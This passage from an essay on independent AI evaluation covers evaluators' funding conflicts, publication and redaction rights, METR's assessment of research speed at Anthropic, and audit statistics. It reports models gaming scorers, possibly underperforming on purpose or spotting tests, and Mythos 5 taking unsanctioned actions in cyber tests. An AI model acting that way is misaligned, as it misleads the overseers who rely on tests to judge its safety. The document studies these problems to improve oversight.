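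More than a third of Transluce's income came from people at two companies whose models it has evaluated. The donors probably gave because they care about safety, and some may want Transluce to be tough on their employer. But they may also own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. METR avoids this possible conflict of interest by refusing donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce could do the same, but that policy would have required it to replace 38 per cent of its revenue.

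### Accenture, Goodfire and Apollo Research

Accenture's work for Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer paying its evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team to evaluate and attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic also says that pooled or government funding would be better.

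The fee alone doesn't break the letter's rule, because the rule concerns *other* commercial business. Accenture also helps companies and governments use AI. If a significant part of that work depended on a partnership with Anthropic, Accenture would break the rule, since a harsh report could damage sales of the product its consultants were installing.

Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The managers who run Accenture's contract with Anthropic might lose their jobs if the contract ended, even though Anthropic could reasonably argue that Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on one client. Arthur Andersen also had many other clients when it audited Enron.

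Accenture's size has advantages too. It can hire faster than a non-profit, and its knowledge of how businesses use AI could help it find failures that a laboratory test would miss. Its work would be more convincing if another organisation with no contract from Anthropic repeated part of it.

An evaluator can also have financial ties to a rival of the developer it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and its current stake is unknown. If Anthropic still holds shares, one of OpenAI's main rivals could gain from the success of a company that studies OpenAI's training.

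In that case, a rival's shareholding could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate a flaw rather than overlook it, and OpenAI would have reason to fear that its methods might reach Anthropic. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it. Its rule on control mentions only the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control an evaluator without breaking that rule. The letter is stricter. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but it doesn't say whether a small shareholding counts as owning.

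Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a company that makes a competing product join the discussion, but don't let them vote on the affected recommendations. OpenAI could similarly let Goodfire's engineers explain what they find inside a model, while evaluators with no stake in either company decide whether the model is safe.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models. Companies that fear scheming need software to monitor their models, so this is an obvious product for Apollo to sell. If Apollo sold it to a developer it was also evaluating, the letter would require both to consider whether the business was significant. A contract that paid half of Apollo's salaries would be significant, while a trial licence for a few hundred dollars would hardly matter.

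Selling monitors to other companies would create a subtler problem, because frightening results about scheming would help sell them. The evaluator would have a reason to judge models too harshly and monitoring too favorably, especially the type it sold. To address this, it could publish the share of its revenue that comes from the product, leave assessments of competing monitors to someone else, and keep the product's sales staff away from unpublished findings.

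### A voluntary assessment of four companies

METR has tried to avoid all commercial ties, but its largest joint assessment shows how much influence companies can have even without such ties. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report on all four.

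None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies offered. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

But each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Suppose five companies joined such an exercise and METR found serious failings at two. If those two left, the public would read only about the three companies without serious failings. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but readers could not have told if it had.

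The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. As a result, a customer or lawmaker would not find out which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

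METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Any careful writer would cut such a claim, but METR's account doesn't show whether it was equally quick to cut weak claims that flattered a company.

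METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. It also shows that refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. METR took no fee from any of the four companies, but it needed all of them to take part and hoped they would take part again. A better agreement would let companies drop out without being named during the first week or two, while they learn what the work involves, but METR could name any company that left after that.

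### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, Gyges argued that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it doesn't have enough staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These reasons are separate, and some are stronger than others.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious objection. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

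The best argument against barring all acquaintance is that few people can assess loss of control and many of them have met, so a ban might leave only evaluators who don't understand the subject. METR's conflict-of-interest policy also asks staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if every detail of a conflict were published. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. It could ask an outside firm to review its conflicts, as Gyges suggests, which would cost little compared with the work the review would protect.

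METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and it lists more than 25 people as technical staff, although not all of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands. Auditors don't need to match a client's workforce, because they can examine samples and concentrate on the riskiest areas. But six people inside Anthropic can't follow everything it does, so METR is too small to be a check on the company if a "check" means continuous supervision of all its work.

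Gyges also objects to free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using their models. METR refuses cash from AI companies, but it accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. It needs some of them to do its job, just as a car inspector needs the car. It can't pay salaries with tokens, and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them. However, METR also uses them for its general research and engineering, which would otherwise cost it money. A donor could pay for the tokens for that work, and METR could publish the value of the rest, broken down by company.

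The argument about donors is more complicated. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of non-profit work on AI, and Gyges reports that its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR emerged. METR has mostly cut that tie, according to Gyges, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

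METR has many other donors, including The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, so no single funder obviously controls it. But the links are close enough to justify a full public list of its large grants, with the amount and original source of each.

The last premise is that Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes. This is true of any voluntary arrangement, and Gyges says METR's staff will know that they have to "play nice". METR's published work suggests that they often haven't. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it employee-like access in October.

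Five days after announcing that access, Anthropic received another bad review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. These examples are good evidence that METR doesn't simply write what Anthropic wants, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product launch.

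Gyges's strongest claim is that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage real oversight. The premises don't support this, because a company that wanted some scrutiny, in a country with no AI regulator able to provide it, might make the same offer. Gyges also argues that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment, not in dangerous technology. The history of TÜV, the German safety inspection organisations, is a counterexample. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865, which grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices.

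METR describes its role more modestly than Amodei does. In its 2024 correction, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied any intention to claim "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges is therefore right that METR can't replace a bank supervisor. But METR has provided limited checks on Anthropic by finding flaws in the company's monitoring and publicly rejecting parts of its reasoning.

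### Other ways to pay

If direct payment distorts results and unpaid work still depends on goodwill, someone else has to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | A strict evaluator may lose the next contract |
| Pooled fund | Developers together, perhaps with donors | The fund | Developers may influence the fund or stop paying |
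| Neutral clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee | The clearinghouse | Developers can stay out; politicians may interfere |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer and evaluator by agreement | Money is unpredictable, and donors may own shares in AI companies |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Usually a government body | Budgets change, and governments have their own interests in AI |

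Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, which suggests that the cost need not be prohibitive.

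An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would also rotate between companies after a set period, so that they didn't become too attached to any one. Rotation is harder in AI because an evaluator may need weeks to learn a company's systems, and there may be nobody equally skilled to replace it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help to start the fund. The Forum represents the companies under evaluation, so even if it helps, it should have no say in who gets the work.

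The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, in which plants could not choose their auditors. However, the fee would be opt-in, and companies with the most to hide would have little reason to join. Congress could give them a reason by making membership a condition of selling to the government.

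The proposal also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of politics. A clearinghouse under government oversight might therefore protect auditors from pressure by developers but expose them to pressure from the White House. An administration could assign a lenient auditor to a company it wanted to succeed as a national champion, or a hostile one to a company it disliked. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would make both kinds of interference harder.

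Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far, and it lets evaluators study questions that no customer would pay for. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, which in turn fund the evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspectors in this way. Most would want to know more before they trusted the inspectors, even if every inspector was honest. His map of these connections doesn't show that any donor changed a finding, and he says his argument concerns public trust as well as actual influence.

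Donors could reduce the problem by giving several years of funding in advance, through a fund that doesn't tell them which evaluations it supports. Public money can offer similar stability if lawmakers set multi-year budgets. The British government funds its own institute, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments also buy AI for their armies and compete for AI investment, so a public evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a company its ministers are courting.

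A combination of safeguards seems safest. Developers could pay into a common fund, a board with no developer representatives could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Grants and public money could support research on harms that the board neglected. Because so few organisations are qualified, the board might at first have to approve evaluators suggested by developers instead of drawing names at random.

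None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a right to enter the building. Even if a pooled fund paid METR for two years, Anthropic could cancel METR's passes after two months. Until a law prevents this, a developer can limit its own power by signing a fixed-term agreement that it may end early only for a serious breach, such as a leak. An outside arbitrator would decide whether the breach occurred.

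## Who decides what is published

An evaluator that keeps its access until the end of an assessment may still be unable to publish its findings. Developers can hold four powers over a report. Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft that a filter failed in 12 of 100 attempts, and quotes the prompts that got past it.

- With a power of approval, the developer can stop the whole report.
- With a redaction right, it can remove some of the information, such as the prompts, and the evaluator can publish the rest.
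- With a power of delay, it can postpone the report, for example until it has repaired the filter.
- With a right to correct factual errors, it can show from its logs that the filter failed only 11 times.

If the agreement loosely defines the powers to delay or redact a report, they can amount to a power to refuse publication. A delay with no end date has the same effect as a refusal. A right to redact any non-public information covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since the evaluator is there to see what the public can't.

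### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one clause, testers could use their work in research and publications only if they first submitted it to OpenAI and got written approval. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause did not limit OpenAI to those grounds.

The clause also made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything testers created or discovered by using those models. It had no exceptions by subject, so a finding that a model insulted speakers of a dialect was as confidential as a finding about nerve agents. Because the clause covered each unreleased version of a model, a tester who had studied an early version could still be bound after a later version launched. Another excerpt lifted confidentiality from non-commercial research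 on the released version. Researchers could therefore repeat their tests on that version, but this would not show the public what OpenAI had learned before the launch.

Another excerpt made the agreement's terms confidential too. Read literally, it meant that if OpenAI blocked a tester's report, the tester couldn't tell anyone about the clause that allowed this. OpenAI weakened that objection by publishing the excerpts itself. It also listed reports it had approved, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Outsiders still can't tell how many drafts OpenAI blocked, or what testers left out because they expected a refusal.

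### A right to describe the gaps

A more recent idea is to always let evaluators tell readers what the developer refused to show them, what it removed from the report, and whether either affected their conclusions. The withheld information stays secret, but readers know that something is missing. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it report refusals, and METR's terms with Anthropic let it report redactions.

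In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat the published evidence as most of the support for those conclusions, at least for the companies that didn't use their right to leave the assessment silently.

The statement depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is important. It also works badly when the evaluator can't describe a gap without revealing the secret, as METR found six months later.

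### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that they also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

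METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The public evidence for this is mostly an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

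A sceptical reader could conclude from these numbers that the acceleration might be small. METR had other evidence, but says Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster, but it let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely.

Mowshowitz reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop research from accelerating further. He says METR observed none that would stop it. This may be the most important finding for anyone trying to predict the next few years, but readers have to accept it without seeing the analysis.

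METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

The table helps readers judge how complete the public case is, but it can't replace the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that other experts might have read differently. They would have lost little by relying on METR's description if Anthropic had removed only one clear measurement.

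Many people will have seen only the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out that this applied only to well-specified tasks.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated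 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI.

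But the number two matters in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than something like more computing power, is a plausible cause. Readers who saw "not yet" would have assumed that Anthropic was below this threshold. If they had also seen the private sentence, they would have known that the company thought it might be above two.

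METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold by November. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

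Anthropic could have redacted the private wording, but it evidently let METR discuss it. This counts in the company's favour, because the comparison was unflattering and gave competitors little help. The case also shows why evaluators should read both versions of a company's report. Anthropic had already shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and for a later review, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version omitted. An evaluator that compares the two versions before publication can ask the company to correct a misleading sentence. In this case, the public had the August wording for almost three months before METR published its comparison.

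### Ajeya Cotra's argument for public evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, a METR employee, was writing for herself, and her subject was loss of control. The redactions in November, six weeks after she published, were a hard test of her view.

Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful models would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them in training. Companies also make claims about this risk that are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks evaluators should investigate the important questions as scientists would, and let others examine what they find.

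She expects three benefits:

1. Companies would learn from one another. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn mainly from one another's published work, which is rarely detailed enough to help much.
2. Outside scientists could help to set standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they have much less to gain than company employees from faster progress.
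3. Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and nobody would be able to tell.

Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and companies' intellectual property make complete openness impossible. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR published an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

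The third benefit is the hardest for a defender of secrecy to dismiss. METR's November assessment may have been excellent, but someone who doubts this cannot check most of the important evidence. The first benefit is what Anthropic's redactions are meant to prevent, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence.

The conflict between publishing evidence and keeping it from competitors is smaller for some subjects than for others. An evaluator could often publish a good method for monitoring AI agents, which would make a competitor safer, and withhold a good method for training models, which would make it faster. METR's assessment was unusually difficult because it was about the speed of research, so the best evidence would often be the information a competitor most wanted.

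Cotra's argument is also weaker where a clear standard exists. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic showed a risk report to 200 employees, as its policy requires, without publishing their names.

### Reasons to keep findings secret

Some findings would help attackers if published. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed them could have helped someone evade the monitoring. A model later trained on the published text might also learn what the monitors miss. A company has much less reason to hide such a flaw after fixing it, so delaying publication is usually enough. Delay is not enough for instructions for making a pathogen, because no software update makes them harmless.

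Avoiding help to competitors is a more doubtful reason for redaction, since secrecy also protects the developer's profits. The public has some interest in this secrecy too, because if Anthropic explained how it had doubled its pace, other companies might copy its methods, and everyone would have less time to make the resulting models safe. This fits with Dario Amodei's call to slow the frontier down. But the same reason could justify redacting nearly everything. One remedy would be to let the evaluator challenge a redaction before an outside referee, who would read the passage in confidence and decide whether the reason applied to it.

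Privacy matters regardless of the company's interests. A person who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts did not agree to appear in an audit, and an employee who criticised a manager in an interview may be easy to recognise. An evaluator can usually protect both people by removing identifying details without hiding the finding.

Openness can also discourage developers from looking for problems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a 2025 note in which METR acknowledged this danger. A company that has to publish every bad result can protect its reputation by running fewer tests. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting which tests the company chose not to run, but only if they knew enough about its work to notice.

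### Boards, lawmakers and timed release

The same METR note proposed that companies share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The simplest such arrangement is to send the full report to the company's board. Directors can act on it quickly, and they already have a duty to keep company secrets. However, directors may share management's wish to avoid a scandal. A body with the power to request a review also may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of its Risk Report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

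On 27 November 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

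The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish information doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic's stated reason is that competitors would benefit, but a committee that keeps the report confidential is not a competitor. The company could still reasonably worry about leaks, because each additional copy gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had probed its systems for internal data in May. But the committee could read the report on Anthropic's premises, with a technical adviser, and leave without a copy. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion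 that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take the choice away from the company.

Elected representatives who read the unredacted material in confidence could say whether the redactions seemed reasonable, though the public still would not see the evidence. A second evaluator could review the science in a similar way, by reading the same material and publishing only whether it agreed with METR. This would give outsiders some check on METR's judgment while revealing very little to competitors. Few organisations have the staff for this, so it may be practical only for the most important assessments.

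Companies can also release information later. Under one of the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, which stayed confidential for as long as they remained trade secrets. If AI progress really has doubled in speed, those two years would bring about as much progress as four years did before, and the models in the report would probably be obsolete. The evidence would help historians and anyone checking the evaluator's record, but it would come too late for most decisions.

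A shorter period would suit Anthropic's reason better. Details of how a company trained its models in October can't speed up competitors who have worked out the same methods by the following summer. The company could review each redaction every six months and publish the passage unless it had a current reason to keep it secret. It would still hold back a few lasting secrets, but would have to justify them at each review.

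### Findings on bias and mental health

Most of these reasons for withholding results are weak when an evaluator finds bias. Knowing that a hiring tool shortlists women less often than men doesn't help anyone attack it and barely helps a competitor build a better one. Delay also harms applicants, who continue to lose interviews while the company works on a repair. If they knew about the problem, some could ask for a person to review their application.

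Evaluators have to be somewhat more careful about what they publish on mental health. Conversations with people in crisis are private, and a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot supply suicide methods is dangerous to publish. An evaluator can leave out the prompt and still report how often it worked and on which model. Transluce named the models in its mental health results without exposing any users, because it had received only anonymised patterns from their chats.

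Developers may also want secrecy because they fear lawsuits. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case. The legal risk to the company is real, but hiding the result is hard to defend because the people who might sue are those whom the tool may have treated unfairly.

The argument for keeping results on unfinished models confidential for a while is stronger. If every bias in an early version became public immediately, a developer might repair everything it could find before inviting evaluators, and the evaluators would have less chance to influence the product. The developer and evaluator could agree to wait until the model's release and then publish the early and final results together. If the developer never releases the model but uses it to screen its own job applicants, the waiting period should end when that use begins. Under the approval clause that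 OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would have needed written permission to publish any of these results.

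## How much confidence an audit can give

Outsiders who read a published result still have to decide how much to believe it. An impact ratio from a small sample or a score from a badly designed test can mislead them. An auditor who combines several weak results may reach a confident conclusion that none of them supports.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking three things about any result: what someone claims about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and its developer claims it reasons like an expert mathematician. The claim may be true, but solving those problems doesn't establish it, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which contest problems barely test.

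### What can distort a single test

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI describes five problems that can make a score misleading. The table shows how each usually affects a test of ability.

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the scorer | The model gets credit through a shortcut, without doing the task | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines to do the task | Too low |
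| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training, or finds them online during the test | Too high |
| Broken tasks | Nobody could solve the task, for example because a file is missing, or the scoring is unfair | Too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model recognises the test and hides what it can do | Too low |

Errors in an audit do more harm when they make a model look safer than it is, because they falsely reassure people. This happens when a score is too low in a test of a dangerous ability, or too high in a test of good behaviour, such as how a chatbot responds to a suicidal message. Contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training, can inflate scores. It is therefore a fairly harmless error when testing for a dangerous ability but a serious one when testing for good behaviour.

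METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows how large the effect can be. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found the model had gamed some of the tasks, and when METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

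The lower figure is a better estimate of how much work the model can do without taking shortcuts, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to danger. A model that finds shortcuts its testers didn't foresee may be worrying for that reason alone. Readers therefore need both figures and the scoring rule that explains the difference.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Apollo Research looked for it in GPT-5.5 by giving the model a reason to fail, which was that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the release. The model still scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on another task. But in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with 0 per cent of the comparison samples, its reasoning text showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

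A model may answer honestly because it suspects it is being tested. The result is still mildly reassuring, since the model could have underperformed and didn't, but it reveals little about what the model would do if it believed the threat. The difference between the two conditions also suggests that the threat itself made the model suspect a test.

Scores also depend on the evaluator's token budget. OpenAI cites tests by UK AISI in which agents attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound and consider reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If an agent completes a simulated break-in in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $40, an attacker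 can expect to pay $2,000 for a success, which many criminals could afford.

### Advice from an international network

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published advice for third-party evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software scores, often with another language model as the judge.

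The network warns evaluators against using the same questions to adjust a test and to report the final score, which it considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings of the instructions on the same 50 questions. The wording makes no difference, and the model has an even chance of getting each question right. The 20 scores will still vary around 50 per cent by chance, and the best will typically be about 63 per cent. An evaluator who reports only that score overstates the model's ability by about 13 percentage points.

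To prevent this, the network suggests using a handful of questions to explore, 70 to 80 per cent to adjust the test, and the rest only for the final score. It also wants evaluators to report the uncertainty in their results, compare automated judges with human ones on a representative sample, and read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs. A transcript may show that a model misunderstood the instructions, which evaluators could not tell from an average score.

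This advice leaves out much of what an auditor of an advanced model needs to know, including red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. For agents, it mostly refers evaluators to other documents. OpenAI's playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment either. Evaluators therefore have detailed instructions for question-and-answer tests but much less guidance on the loss-of-control questions that most embedded evaluators are studying.

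### When more tests don't help

A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AISI shows why test awareness is a difficult problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the institute's cyber test that reached the live internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

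Statistics can't show whether a model with a clean test result has become safer or has only learned to recognise the test, because evaluators would expect the same result in both cases. Suppose a newer model took no unsanctioned actions in 43 runs. If it had the same tendency as Mythos 5, the chance of that would be (34/43)⁴³, or about one in 24,000. That makes luck an implausible explanation, but it doesn't help evaluators choose between the other two.

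Evaluators can search a model's reasoning text for signs that it is aware of being tested, and the international network asks them to report any they find. The network also warns that a model may be aware of a test without its reasoning text showing this. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals. Such access might help them distinguish between the two explanations, though not yet reliably.

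### What a clean test rules out

Even a valid test leaves some uncertainty. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent by the 3/*n* rule, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

If people use the product ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, evaluators would need three million trials without a failure.

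The calculation also depends on some assumptions that real tests often break:

- The trials are independent. If evaluators write 300 scenarios and run each one ten times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they really have only 300 trials. The bound rises to 1 per cent, or 100,000 failures a day.
- The trials resemble real use. A random sample of ordinary requests says little about people who deliberately look for weaknesses and share what they find.
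- The judge recognises every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to 0.125 per cent, or 12,500 failures a day.

The acceptable number of failures also depends on their severity. In a product that people use ten million times a day, ten thousand clumsy answers may be tolerable, but ten thousand sets of instructions for suicide would not be.

### What a clean audit report rules out

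An audit also looks for flaws in the company, such as monitors that would miss sabotage by a model. How reassuring a clean report is depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand and how often the audit would catch it.

If 20 of 100 similar developers have a serious flaw, an audit that catches such flaws 60 per cent of the time finds 12 of them and misses eight. Assuming no false positives, 88 developers get clean reports, and about 9 per cent of those have the flaw. Under the same assumption, an audit that catches 95 per cent of flaws misses one, so 81 developers get clean reports and about 1 per cent of those have the flaw.

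If *p* is the probability of a flaw before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit would detect it, the probability of a flaw after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Both inputs are partly guesswork. A reader who initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent rather than 20 should still put it at 29 per cent after a clean report from the weaker audit. If the flaw is in a model that usually recognises tests, the detection rate might be only 10 per cent, and a clean report would then reduce the probability only from 20 to 18 per cent. The calculation also treats a flaw as either present or absent, whereas real monitors can be bad to different degrees.

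A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If there is a 9 per cent probability that a system is flawed after one clean report, a clean report from a second evaluator who independently catches 60 per cent of flaws lowers it to about 4 per cent. If both evaluators use the same method and share its blind spot, the probability stays at 9 per cent however many clean reports they write.

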